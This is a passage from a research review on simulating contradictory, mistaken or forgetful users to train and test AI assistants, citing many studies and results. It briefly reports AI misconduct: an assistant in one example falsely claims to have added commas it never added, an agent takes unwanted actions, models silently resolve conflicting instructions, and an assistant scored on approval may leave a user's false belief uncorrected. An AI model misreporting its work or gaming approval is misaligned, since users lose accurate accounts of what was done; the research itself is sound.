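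Evans and colleagues distinguish two types of people who discount in this way. Naive people don't foresee the reversal, while sophisticated people do and might tell the assistant on Monday to ignore any later request for a cheaper flight. In the paper's example, a naive person sets out for a vegetarian café and gives in to a doughnut shop on the way, while a sophisticated person takes a longer route to avoid the shop. When someone chose doughnuts twice and the café once, the paper's model still gave a 59 per cent probability that they preferred the café, whereas a model without time inconsistency inferred that they preferred doughnuts.

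This lets a designer simulate a reversal while keeping the hidden goal well defined. The traveller's values before discounting never change, and by those values arriving on time is worth the extra €150. But treating them as the real goal is a moral choice as well as a technical one. The traveller might say on Wednesday that Monday's plan was extravagant, and an assistant trained to favour Monday's plan could learn to overrule people whenever they become more careful with money.

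Reversals can have other causes. In *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs*, Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski (2022) simulated people who are too optimistic about what an AI will do later. An AI with a model of these people could infer their limits and nudge them towards better decisions. But people accept the AI's actions only if their beliefs are close enough to its own, and aligning them can be costly.

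People may also reverse a choice because they are learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies how to infer the goals of someone who starts out choosing badly and improves. It gives guarantees for some methods and proves that no guarantee is possible in other cases.

### Telling corrections, changes of mind and contradictions apart

Suppose the traveller asks for "a Friday flight" and later says "book the cheapest one, any day". This contradiction can arise in three different ways.

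| | What happened | Hidden goal | What a good assistant does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | The traveller said "Friday" by mistake and only cares about the price | Never changes, and fits the second message | Follows the second message and drops the first |
| Change of mind | The appointment has moved to Sunday | Changes between the messages, and each message fits the goal at the time | Follows the second message, keeps any earlier wishes that still apply, and mentions the cost of undoing anything it has already booked |
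| Unresolved contradiction | The traveller must still land by seven on Friday but is now thinking only about the price | Never changes, and does not fit the second message | Delays the booking, explains that the cheapest flight lands on Saturday, and asks when the traveller needs to arrive |

A designer can label each case by checking whether the stored goal θ changed between the messages and whether each message fits θ as it was when the message was sent. If θ changed and both messages fit, the traveller has changed their mind. If θ stayed the same, a second message that fits is a correction, and one that doesn't fit leaves the contradiction unresolved.

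The assistant has to rely on what the traveller says. "Sorry, I meant" suggests a correction, and "my meeting has moved" suggests a change of mind. If the traveller gives no such explanation and the ticket is non-refundable, the assistant should ask before booking.

The assistant also has to ask the right question. If it asks "Friday or the cheapest?", the traveller may answer "Friday", and the assistant may then book the flight that lands at half past eleven. Neither instruction mentioned the deadline, so the assistant needs to ask when the traveller has to arrive, rather than which instruction to follow.

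If every conflict in training is a correction or a change of mind, the assistant will learn to always follow the latest instruction. If 30 per cent of unexplained conflicts are unresolved contradictions, following the latest instruction wastes a €90 ticket in each of those cases. The average loss is €27 per unexplained conflict, before counting missed appointments, and most travellers would rather answer a question than risk that.

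Language models often notice a conflict between instructions without mentioning it. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) gave models instructions to follow two incompatible personas. When asked directly whether the two were compatible, the models raised the conflict in 96 per cent of their responses. When they were doing a task, half of their responses didn't mention it, and only 7 per cent stated that the personas were incompatible. *ConInstruct* (2025) also distinguishes models that point out a conflict and ask the user about it from models that point it out and then resolve it themselves. A designer has to decide which behaviour to reward. Resolving the conflict without asking may be fine when choosing the tone of an email, but it is risky when booking a non-refundable ticket.

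Adapting when a principal openly changes the goal is a separate skill. *AgentChangeBench* (Rana and Man, 2025) tested models with customers who switch goals partway through a conversation. On airline bookings, GPT-4o adapted to 92.2 per cent of the switches, while a Gemini model of the time adapted to 48.6 per cent.

### Scripting a contradiction

A script for a contradictory principal must include the value of θ at every turn, the two conflicting messages, the reason for the conflict, and the reply the principal will give when the assistant points out the conflict. Without this reply, even a good assistant cannot succeed. *AppWorld-UL* (2026) does something similar for impossible requests. For example, it removes a requested item from the environment and records which alternative the user would accept after learning of the problem.

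*Beyond expert users* (2026) describes a way to control how a simulated principal changes during a conversation. Its simulated shopper discovers more of its own preferences as the conversation goes on. A program keeps a list of the preferences the shopper knows about so far, and the language model writes each message from that list alone. A program could keep a similar list of what a contradictory traveller has in mind, which would include the deadline on Monday but not on Wednesday, while θ is stored separately and stays fixed.

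Language models don't always follow such scripts. *EAU* (2026) notes that they may reveal hidden information or invent answers, so it uses a rule-based user with probability ε and a language model otherwise. To simulate a contradiction, the rule-based user could send the two conflicting messages and the language model could write the others.

As another safeguard, *AcCoRD* (2026) uses a second model call to compare each reply with the user's instructions and the conversation so far. An inconsistency triggers up to five rewrites. This check could remove a deliberate contradiction unless the instructions explicitly call for it. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains simulators to be more consistent, on the grounds that incoherent dialogue adds noise to an assistant's training. Making simulators more consistent is compatible with studying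 a planned contradiction, since the designer also wants to remove any unplanned ones.

### The missing experiment

A search for training studies from 2025 and 2026 found none that isolates the effect of contradictory principals. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, orders the simulated users in existing training methods from cooperative to vague, emotional and persona-driven, but has no separate category for contradictory users. Some groups prompt simulators to be incoherent or uncooperative, but Bao and colleagues warn that even prompting a simulator to be vaguer also changes what the user knows and wants.

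The closest case is in *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026), a paper on a robot assistant that learns people's preferences. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 plays a user instructed to state the opposite of its assigned preferences, change its answers between turns, and never give the correct one. This is closer to sabotage than to human error. A confused traveller will usually mention a deadline if the assistant asks about it, but this simulated user never would, so an assistant trained with it would have little reason to ask.

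The cross-evaluation by Bao and colleagues is a good template for the missing experiment. One assistant would practise with consistent principals and another with principals who sometimes contradict themselves, on the same tasks and with the same hidden goals. Both assistants would then be tested with each kind of principal, and finally with people. Until someone runs this experiment, the case for training with contradictions rests on models' tendency not to mention conflicts and the expectation that practice would change this.

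## Simulating a principal who believes something false

When a principal's instruction rests on a false belief, asking what they want won't reveal the mistake. The assistant has to find out what they believe, and the right help depends on what the belief is about.

### Three things to be wrong about

Suppose the traveller, who still has to land in Lisbon by seven on Friday, says "Book the €150 flight". That flight lands at half past eleven. Any of three false beliefs could explain the request.

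| Subject of the belief | What the traveller believes | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about the task | The €150 flight lands at 4 p.m. | Giving the real arrival time |
| How the world responds to actions | The airline will let them switch to the earlier flight for free | Explaining, before they pay, that it won't |
| What the assistant has done | The assistant has already removed every flight that lands after seven | Admitting that it hasn't, and then doing it |

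A traveller who plans to switch flights already knows the arrival time, so hearing it again won't change their mind. Telling the arrival time to the traveller who trusts the list would prevent this mistake, but they would still trust the list when choosing a flight home.

The request is the same in all three cases, but the assistant can tell them apart by pointing out that the flight lands at 11:30 p.m. and asking if that is all right. One traveller will say no, a second will mention the plan to switch, and a third will ask why the flight was on the list.

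The assistant also has to check each belief against a different source: the timetable, the airline's rules, or its own record of what it has done. It should defer to the principal about the goal, but not about the facts.

### Two states

To build a mistaken principal, a designer can keep two versions of the world and let the principal act on the wrong one:

1. Store the real state *s*, including the flights, the airline's rules and everything the assistant has done. The environment uses it to work out what each action does.
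2. Copy it to make the believed state *ŝ*, and change one entry, such as an arrival time, a rule or a line in the assistant's record.
3. Draw the principal's messages from π_H(m | ŝ, θ), so that they make sense given the hidden goal and the false belief.
4. After each message from the assistant, apply a rule that determines whether *ŝ* changes.
5. Score the outcome with *s* and θ, because an assistant scored on approval might do best by leaving the false belief in place.

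The rule in step 4 determines what the assistant learns about correcting people. If nothing changes the traveller's mind, the assistant learns that explaining doesn't help. If any objection changes the traveller's mind, the assistant learns to object without giving a reason. A better rule would have the traveller drop the belief when the assistant gives the arrival time, but keep it when the assistant only asks "are you sure?"

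A language model that writes the principal's messages should see only *ŝ*. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026) studied games and simulations that give the model the whole state of the world and ask it to speak as one character. In most replies, open-weight models used information that the character could not have heard or understood, although most of the models could identify what the character perceived. For example, a model playing a character who didn't speak Spanish still used what another character had said in Spanish. Adding a note to the state that the character had not understood the sentence prevented this.

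### People with the wrong model of the controls

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, studied false beliefs about how the world responds to actions. Their simulated people choose actions with the Boltzmann formula, but they calculate each action's value using their own beliefs about how the controls work, T̂, in place of the true probabilities P in the planning equation.

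One simulated person has the arrow keys mixed up. Another moves a point around a screen and thinks the keys set its speed, when they set its acceleration. This person ignores inertia, so the point swings back and forth around the target or flies off the screen. Each keypress would be sensible if the person were right about the controls.

Reddy and colleagues recover T̂ by finding the version of the controls that makes the person's recorded actions most likely. They need to know the person's goal in each recording, and the recordings must cover several different goals, because with only one, a T̂ in which every key leads straight to the target would explain any behaviour. The assistant then uses T̂ to work out where the person expected a keypress to take them, and performs the action whose real result comes closest to that.

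The same estimate, T̂, helps infer goals. In a grid world where the simulated person had the keys mixed up, a standard method that assumed they understood the controls could not learn what they wanted. It succeeded when Reddy and colleagues gave it T̂.

They then tested the method on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, the game from their experiments with copilots. Each person played 45 rounds alone and 45 with help. People played as if the game were slower than it was, and often hit the ground too hard. With help, they landed successfully more often and crashed less often (p < .0001 for both). Their agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale, even though the assistant was changing their commands.

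To help each person, the assistant used a model fitted to earlier participants. When the researchers later fitted a model to that person's own play, it matched the earlier one. People therefore seem to share this mistake, so a designer could build it into a simulated pilot without studying every user.

However, the study doesn't prove that people had a false belief about the game's speed. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that people may know the real rules but plan with simpler ones to save effort. Slow reactions might also produce similar play. This matters for an assistant that talks, because telling people the true speed would help only if they were wrong about it.

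### Beliefs that fade

Forgetting can also make a principal's beliefs less accurate. Zhu and colleagues simulate a forgetful person in a T-shaped maze. The person can look into a room to see an object, such as a ball, and must then walk to whichever end of the maze has the same object. At every step, they forget each sighting of the object with probability λ, and they act on the sightings they still remember.

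If λ = 0.4, a single sighting has a 22 per cent chance of being remembered for three steps (0.6³). With three sightings of the same age, there is a 52 per cent chance that at least one will be remembered, so the simulated person looks several times. At λ = 0.7, the person sets off for the goal, forgets the object and goes back to check. At λ = 1, looking is useless, so the person guesses.

The assistant can estimate λ by watching the person act. For each of several possible values, it simulates many versions of what the person might remember. At every step it works out what a person with each memory would do, and gives more weight to the values of λ that predicted the person's real action. On average, the error in its estimate fell by 90 per cent within 45 steps.

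Zhu and colleagues also trained an assistant that knew where the goal was but had to infer how forgetful the person was. It could do nothing, remind the person of what they had seen, or tell them where to go. Reminders carried a small penalty and directions a larger one. The assistant rarely helped people with a λ of 0.3 or less, and gave reminders and some directions to those between 0.4 and 0.8. People at 0.9 or above would probably forget a reminder at once, so it mostly gave them directions.

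These people were all simulated, and the assistant already knew the rules of the maze and how forgetting worked, except for the value of λ. Forgetting in this maze also leaves people unsure instead of confidently wrong, because it replaces a sighting with a blank. To simulate a traveller who misremembers 11:30 p.m. as 4 p.m., a designer would need a rule that replaces one fact with another. Such a traveller may need the same correction twice, when choosing the flight and again before paying.

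### Whether language models can play mistaken people

A language model has to put a simulated traveller's beliefs into words, and its own knowledge can keep it from expressing the false ones faithfully. A designer can hide the timetable from the model, but can't remove what the model learned in training.

Models also tend to assume that people are rational. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict which of two gambles people would choose, using 9,831 problems with recorded human choices. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the choices that maximize average winnings, but only 0.48 with people's real choices. When it was told to make the choices itself, as a participant would, the correlation with the maximizing choices was still 0.90. Its predictions of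 what monkeys would choose were closer to people's real choices than its predictions for people were.

Human judges may not notice when a simulated principal is too rational, because people, like language models, assume that others are rational. When GPT-4o inferred what someone liked from their choices, its answers correlated with people's answers at 0.97.

False beliefs may be especially hard to imitate. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) gave models classic psychology questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten questions about beliefs correctly, while the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash got five right and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro got two. On questions about preferences, the larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers. This seems to conflict with Liu and colleagues' finding that stronger models made more rational predictions about gambles. One possible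 reason is that models learn from many texts that include the classic experiments and people's typical answers to them. Both studies tested models from 2023 and 2024.

A designer can instead state the false belief and ask the model to reason from it. Ross and Andreas (2025), in *Learning to Make MISTAKEs*, tested this with multiple-choice maths questions. For example, a student who thinks the range of a set is its largest number should answer 17 for 2, 2, 4, 17 and −10, although the correct answer is 27. GPT-4.1 solved 92.4 per cent of the questions, but when told to answer as a student with a given misconception, it chose the matching wrong answer only 66.3 per cent of the time. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the figures were 74.1 and 40.6 per cent. Guessing at random among the three wrong answers would pick the matching one 33 per cent of the time.

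Ross and Andreas also developed a way to train models for this task without examples from students. A model starts with a wrong answer and suggests a misconception that would explain it. A second model then answers the question as a student with that misconception. If it reaches the same wrong answer, the example counts for more in training. The method raised a small Llama model's score only modestly, from 40.8 to 44.4 per cent, but a designer could use the same check to confirm that a traveller's false belief leads to the request in the script.

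Newer models don't seem to have solved the problem. In *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 scored 57 per cent on 100 questions from the same type of test. An 8-billion-parameter model rose from 46 per cent to between 56 and 58 per cent after training to simulate people. With only 100 questions, each score could be off by about ten points, and the scores aren't directly comparable with GPT-4.1's. GPT-5.4 scored 88 per cent on a classic test of tracking characters' false beliefs, so it seems much better at identifying what a mistaken person believes than at reasoning like one.

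Even when a model starts with the right mistake, it may give it up too easily. Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, had models play students who had given a wrong answer, such as 82 − 25 = 63. This student subtracts the smaller digit from the larger one in each column. The model then received one of three replies from a teacher. Targeted feedback addressed the student's real misconception, misaligned feedback addressed a different one, and generic feedback only said that the answer was wrong. If F_T, F_M and F_G are the shares of students who switch to the correct answer after each type, the Selective Flip Score is

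SFS = F_T − ½(F_M + F_G).

A score of 1 means only targeted feedback works, and a score of 0 means the content of the feedback makes no difference on average. On arithmetic problems, Llama-3.3-70B switched after 91 per cent of targeted replies, 89 per cent of misaligned ones and 73 per cent of generic ones, for a score of 0.10. All seven models scored close to zero. A traveller simulated by one of these models would drop a false belief as soon as the assistant objected, whether or not the objection made sense.

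The test was harsh in that it gave the models the student's wrong answer but not the misconception behind it. The standard is also debatable, since a real student who is told only that an answer is wrong may check it and find the error. Still, fine-tuning on examples of students who changed their minds only after targeted feedback raised the score by up to 0.56.

Another option is to prompt the model to predict the person instead of playing them. *HACHIMI-II* (2026) found that prompting models to play students produced much the same student each time, whose accuracy depended on the model and the prompt. Predicting a student's behaviour from an explicit description of how they think worked better. To predict that a student will wrongly average two speeds, for example, the model needs both the correct method and the point where the student departs from it, so its knowledge helps.

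*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) proposes a separate supervisor model that estimates how likely the simulated person is to know each fact. If the person probably wouldn't know it, the supervisor prompts for a new reply that doesn't use it.

### Practising with partners who assert falsehoods

An assistant that practises with mistaken principals also has to learn when to believe them. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) studied this by having two small language models discuss trivia questions. They prompted the models sometimes to persuade their partner and sometimes to give in or hold out. They generated several possible replies at every turn, which produced a tree of possible conversations.

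Each reply earned a point if its answer was correct, plus all the points earned by the replies that followed from it. Training then favoured the higher-scoring of two replies to the same message. In some of these pairs, the better reply resisted a partner who was wrong, and in others it accepted a correction from a partner who was right. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained one version of each model only to resist, another only to accept, and a third to do both, using equal numbers of each kind of pair. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-70B. The last column comes from a separate test in which the partner always argues for something false.

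| Training | Kept a correct answer when the partner was wrong | Accepted a correct answer when the partner was right | Adopted misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 60.8% |
| Accept only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 85.8% |
| Resist only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 15.1% |
| Both | 80.4% | 68.7% | 22.7% |

The model trained to resist almost stopped accepting corrections, but it would have looked best in a test that used only misinformation. It kept its correct answers no more often than the untrained model, possibly because some training runs produced a model that refused to answer. With the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, training to resist raised the rate at which the model kept correct answers from 27 to 55 per cent, but lowered the rate at which it accepted corrections from 59 to 19 per cent.

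Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also examined how the smaller model, after balanced training, decided whether to change its answer. It did so when it assigned the partner's answer a high probability and its own a low one, and the partner's apparent confidence made no significant difference. This works for trivia because the model has often seen the answer in training. It would not work for the traveller's flight, since the model can't know today's timetable without looking it up. The partners were also language models, so the study doesn't show how well the training would work with people.

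### Pairing each mistaken principal with one who is right

These results suggest pairing every mistaken principal in training with one who sounds the same but is right. Otherwise the assistant can learn to distrust a phrase or a tone of voice instead of checking the facts.

The two-state construction makes such pairs easy to produce. The principal's message depends only on *ŝ* and θ, so a designer can generate it once and use it in two worlds. Suppose the traveller says, "Book the €150 flight, it gets in before seven." In one world the flight lands at 11:30 p.m., and in the other at 6:30 p.m. Only the timetable shows whether the traveller is right. For the other two kinds of belief, the designer would make the belief true in one world, where the airline allows free switching or the assistant has removed the late flights, and false in the other.

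Whether checking is worthwhile also depends on the proportion of travellers who are wrong. Suppose the right outcome is worth 1, the wrong one is worth 0, and checking the timetable subtracts 0.05. An assistant that always checks scores 0.95. If half the travellers are wrong, it would score only 0.5 by always booking or always objecting. But if 98 per cent are wrong, it can score 0.98 by always objecting, and it can score the same by always booking if 98 per cent are right. With these values, checking is the best policy only if between 5 and 95 per cent of travellers are wrong. If a missed appointment is much worse than an unnecessary objection, checking is worthwhile even when fewer than 5 per cent are wrong.

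The two travellers should also react to objections the same way until they see evidence. If the assistant mistakenly says the flight lands too late, the traveller whose belief is correct should hold firm, which gives the assistant a reason to look again. A simulator that gives in to every objection, like those Do and colleagues tested, would not give the assistant that reason.

Some beliefs are impossible to check. If the airline doesn't publish its rules on switching flights, the assistant can't tell whether a traveller is right about them, so it can only explain the risk and let the traveller decide. How strongly it should warn the traveller depends on how often real travellers are wrong about this, which a designer can learn only from data on real people.

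## Writing the mistakes into a prompt or learning them from human conversations

To get a language model to make mistakes like a person, a designer can describe the mistakes in a prompt or train the model on messages that people wrote. A prompt needs no human data and lets the designer choose each mistake. Human messages contain the mistakes people actually make, in roughly the proportions people make them, but the mistakes are not labeled.

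### Asking for mistakes in a prompt

One widely used prompt comes from *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025), a project that trains assistants to collaborate over several turns. Suh and colleagues reused it for their role-played users. The prompt tells the model playing the user to save effort by starting with vague demands, to overlook false statements if the user knows little about the subject, and to "Occasionally Make Mistakes", such as misspellings, incorrect dates and wrong information.

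The model simulating the user determines which mistakes occur, and the environment doesn't record them. For example, a simulated traveller might say Thursday instead of Friday. In Suh and colleagues' set-up, the stored goal is a short summary of what the user wants. The language models that score the assistant receive this summary, but if it doesn't mention the day, they can't detect the mistake.

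Hand-written traits are more specific. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (Shim, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes users who request unavailable services, wander off topic, lose patience or send incomplete messages. *Impatient Users Confuse AI Agents* (He, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tests agents with impatient, sceptical, incoherent and confused users. According to *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, both studies found that these traits can greatly change an agent's success rate. But most of the traits concern manner or cooperation, and incoherence and confusion come closest to contradictions and false beliefs.

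Models also tend to overact, which *RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) calls directive amplification. As Phan and colleagues summarize it, hand-written instructions produce exaggerated behaviour, and the exaggeration varies with the underlying model.

Phan and colleagues found an example in their simulator, MIMESIS. A script describes a private person who is reluctant to share information unless absolutely necessary and who wants to swap a desk lamp for the cheapest one available. The human participant asked why the agent needed a name and postcode, and then gave both. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 gave both details without hesitating. The larger version of MIMESIS kept refusing and finally asked for a transfer. An assistant that practised with this simulator could learn that explaining why it needs the name is pointless, even though the human participant needed little persuasion.

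A capable model playing a user may not make some human mistakes. In another of the paper's examples, an assistant told someone learning English that it had added missing commas to two sentences, but it had added none. The real learner thanked it and moved on, and so did MIMESIS. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, playing the same learner, all questioned the corrections. This is only one conversation, but it suggests that role-played users may be too good at catching the assistant's errors.

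### Training on what users wrote

Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, reversed the usual way of training a chatbot. Their model, UserLM, learns to write the user's messages instead of the assistant's replies. Suh and colleagues followed the same approach with WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and OpenAI's models:

1. Filter the collection, which left 268,636 English conversations for training.
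2. Have a language model summarize what each user wanted.
3. Give the simulator this summary and the conversation so far, and train it to predict the user's next message.
4. Add a special marker after the user's last message, so that the simulator also learns when to leave.

In one of these conversations, the user wants to turn a website into a PDF. The assistant explains how, and the user asks, "Can you do that for me?" The assistant replies that it can't, and the user leaves. The user seems to have a false belief about what the assistant can do, and nobody had to write that belief into a prompt.

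However, the summary comes from the conversation itself, so it can miss what the person really wanted. If a traveller asks for "a Friday flight" and never mentions the deadline, the summary won't mention it either. The simulator can learn to make the same omission, but the environment has no deadline to score the assistant against.

Training on user messages can also make a model worse at acting out a mistake that the designer has chosen. Phan and colleagues tested this by asking models which wrong answer a student with a given misconception would choose. Their starting model, Qwen3.5-9B, scored 60.7 per cent before training on user messages and 25.7 per cent after. People's messages don't include their reasoning, so the model had learned to answer with much less reasoning, a median of 56 words instead of 540. The finished simulator, which was also trained on people's reports of their thoughts,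 scored 63.0 per cent.

### Changing only the simulated user

Suh and colleagues ran the clearest comparison of the two approaches. They trained copies of one small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, each with a different simulated user based on the same 14-billion-parameter model. Two language models scored how well the assistant had served the user's goal in each finished conversation, and these scores were the reward.

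The simplest simulated user role-played every message using the *CollabLLM* prompt. The other three started each conversation with a real person's message. One of them then followed the same prompt, while another drew its instructions at random from a set that included that prompt and several traits based on those of Shim and colleagues. The third was fine-tuned on WildChat and wrote the remaining messages based on that training.

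The researchers then tested the assistants on WildBench, which is made from 1,024 real conversations kept out of training. Each assistant writes the next reply in every conversation, and other language models check that reply against a list of about 11 requirements. The table gives the share of requirements each assistant met and how often it beat the untrained assistant, with a tie counted as half a win.

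| Practice partner | Requirements met | Wins on WildBench | Wins with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | – | – |
| Role-played throughout | 53.6% | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Role-played after a real first message | 56.6% | 59.9% | – |
| Role-played with varied traits after a real first message | 57.7% | 61.3% | – |
| Fine-tuned, after a real first message | 61.5% | 68.4% | 58.1% |

The last column comes from a study with 283 people. Each person chose a writing task, such as a blog post about learning a language, and talked to two assistants side by side for at least five turns. After each turn, they picked the better reply and continued from it. People preferred the assistant trained with the fully role-played user to the untrained one 50.6 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 46.5 to 54.9), so training with this user had no detectable benefit. They preferred the assistant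 trained with the fine-tuned user to the untrained one 58.1 per cent of the time (54.3 to 61.8), and to the one trained with the role-played user 57.3 per cent of the time (53.4 to 61.1).

This is strong evidence that the choice of simulator matters to people, since everything else about the training was the same. But fine-tuning wasn't the only difference between the two simulators in the human study, because only the fine-tuned one began with real messages. On WildBench, real first messages alone raised the share of requirements met by 3.0 points, out of a 7.9-point gap between training with the fully role-played user and training with the fine-tuned one. Fine-tuning still helped when both users began with real messages. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user beat the one trained with varied traits 58.5 per cent of the time, though nobody has repeated that comparison with people.

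The human study also covered only writing, where the choice of simulator seems to matter most. On WildBench, the fine-tuned user's advantage over the fully role-played one was 12.9 points in creative writing and 10.2 in editing, while the difference in mathematics and programming was not statistically significant. Someone who asks for a blog post has few facts to get wrong, so the study can't show whether either assistant would have caught a traveller's false belief.

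### Larger simulators and unfamiliar ones

A better role-player might be cheaper than human data. Suh and colleagues tried this by using two newer models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, to play the user with varied traits. The resulting assistants met 57.5 and 59.2 per cent of the requirements, compared with 57.7 per cent for the original, and neither beat the original by a statistically significant margin. The assistant trained with Qwen3-32B narrowly beat the one trained with Qwen3-14B, at 53.3 per cent (plus or minus 2.7), so a larger role-player may help a little.

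Increasing the simulated user's size helped more when the user was fine-tuned than when it was a prompted role-player. Assistants trained with fine-tuned users of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters met 60.7, 61.5 and 64.8 per cent of the requirements. Most of the improvement came between 14 and 32 billion, and the assistant trained with the larger user beat the other 56.8 per cent of the time. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger role-player writes more fluently without becoming more like a person, whereas a larger fine-tuned model copies people more accurately. The larger fine-tuned models were also better at predicting what real users wrote next.

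They also paired every assistant with every simulated user. The table gives the average score out of 100. The final row is for a simulated user that was fine-tuned on a later set of WildChat conversations and that no assistant had trained with.

| Tested with | Untrained | Trained with role-played user | Trained with role-played user, real first message | Trained with role-played user, varied traits | Trained with fine-tuned user |
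|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-played | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-played, real first message | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Role-played, varied traits | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Fine-tuned on later conversations | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

The assistant that practised with the fine-tuned user scored highest in every row, though its lead with the fully role-played user was too small to be meaningful. Each of the other assistants came within 1.0 point of it when tested with the user they had practised with, but they all fell further behind with the fine-tuned users. The gaps were largest with the unfamiliar fine-tuned user, at 6.0 points or more.

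However, training helped less than these scores suggest. The assistant trained with the fully role-played user gained 20 points with that user and 12 with each fine-tuned user, but people liked it no better than the untrained assistant. The same models provided both the training reward and these scores, so some of the gain may come from the assistant learning what those models score highly.

Suh and colleagues also trained an assistant on the real conversations without a simulator. It wrote the next reply in each conversation, and the same models scored it. On WildBench, this assistant met 61.0 per cent of the requirements, statistically tied with the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user. WildBench favours this method because the test has the same format as the training. With the five simulated users, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user scored 0.9 to 2.2 points higher. Human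 raters haven't compared the two assistants, so for anyone who already has a large set of real conversations, it makes sense to try training on them directly before building a simulator.

### Evolving personas to match human records

*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* uses human conversations to improve the prompt instead of the model. Its method, Persona Policies, searches for a program that writes instructions for simulated users. Given a task, the program prompts a language model for up to ten different people and assigns behaviours to each one. It then writes 150 to 250 words of instructions for each person. A simulator follows each set of instructions in a conversation with a fixed agent.

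The method reduces each conversation to 19 numbers, such as the average length of the user's messages and how often they are polite, push back or express uncertainty. A classifier estimates the probability that these numbers came from a real person. The method also measures how well the simulated users, F, cover the range of real people, H:

err(F, H) = mean over h in H of min_f ‖h − f‖ + mean over f in F of min_h ‖f − h‖.

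The error is large if some real people have no simulated counterpart, or if some simulated users resemble no real person. Coverage is the larger of zero and 1 − err/(2d), where err is this error and d is the average distance between two real people.

For example, suppose message length is the only measurement, and three real people write 3, 9 and 20 words per message. If every simulated user writes 9, the distances from the real people are 6, 0 and 11, so the error is 17/3, or about 5.7. The average distance between two of the real people is about 11.3, which gives a coverage of 0.75. Adding simulated users who write 3 and 20 words would raise the coverage to 1.

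A program's total score is a weighted average of the classifier's probability and the coverage. After each round, one language model critiques the most and least human-like conversations, and another uses the critique to edit the program. The search keeps a varied collection of good programs and runs for up to 70 rounds.

On retail tasks with one simulator, the classifier gave ordinary simulated users an average 0.11 probability of being human. Asking a model for ten varied people raised this to 0.29, and the evolved program to 0.78. Real people scored 0.95. The evolved instructions describe specific habits, such as answering only one requested detail at a time. The search found similar behaviour even when it started from polite, forthcoming, trusting and patient users, so the difficult behaviour came from matching the human records rather than from the designer's starting list.

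None of the 19 measurements checks whether the user's statements are true, and the personas leave the user's goals and facts unchanged. The method therefore selects for human-like manner and pacing, not for human-like mistakes. It can make a simulated traveller wait to mention the deadline until the assistant asks, but it isn't meant to make the traveller believe that a late flight arrives early.

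### Agents trained with evolved personas

The researchers then trained two versions of Gemma 4 31B on transcripts of successful customer-service conversations. One version learned from conversations with ordinary simulated users, and the other from a mix of those conversations and ones with evolved personas. Both versions received the same amount of data and training.

In a live study, 36 people played customers in 239 chats without knowing which agent they were chatting with. The interface revealed the customer's details gradually and suggested what the customer might feel or want next, but participants wrote their own messages.

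| Measure | Ordinary users only | With evolved personas |
|---|---|---|
| Task succeeded | 29.5% | 36.4% |
| Participant thought the task was complete | 56.0% | 62.6% |
| Agent took an unwanted action | 18.6% | 10.2% |
| Uses of software tools per chat | 7.93 | 4.98 |
| Turns per chat | 13.5 | 15.2 |

The paper's headline 23 per cent improvement in task success is relative, and the absolute gain is 6.9 percentage points. If the chats are treated as independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for that gain runs from about −5 to 19 points, so the agents may not really differ in success. Unwanted actions fell by 8.4 points, and the interval for that drop only just includes zero.

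The paper also reports odds ratios adjusted for differences between tasks. After adjustment, the odds of success were 2.06 times as high with the new agent, compared with about 1.4 times before, and the reduction in unwanted actions was smaller. Neither estimate is very reliable, because there were only about four chats for each combination of task and agent.

The measures suggest that the agent was more careful. It used its tools less, took fewer unwanted actions, and talked to the customer for longer. An extra turn or two is worth it to avoid booking a non-refundable ticket the customer doesn't want. Confirming the benefit would require a larger study.

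The researchers also tested the agents on 40 retail tasks with the four difficult users from He and colleagues. The new agent's average success rate was 25.0 per cent, against 21.3 per cent for the agent trained only with ordinary users. Nearly all of the gain came from the confused user, who keeps second-guessing earlier turns. With that user, success rose from 27.5 to 40.0 per cent, which amounts to five more successes. With the incoherent user, both agents succeeded 22.5 per cent of the time.

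### Thirteen behaviours from real conversations

MIMESIS, the simulator built by Phan and colleagues, combines training on human messages with explicit instructions to misbehave. Its two versions, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, first learned to predict users' messages from 21.2 million examples. They then learned to write a private thought before each message by training on ThoughtTrace, a set of 2,155 conversations in which users had explained why they sent each message and how they reacted to the replies. Finally, they practised 24 tasks by reinforcement learning, including one that rewards difficult behaviour.

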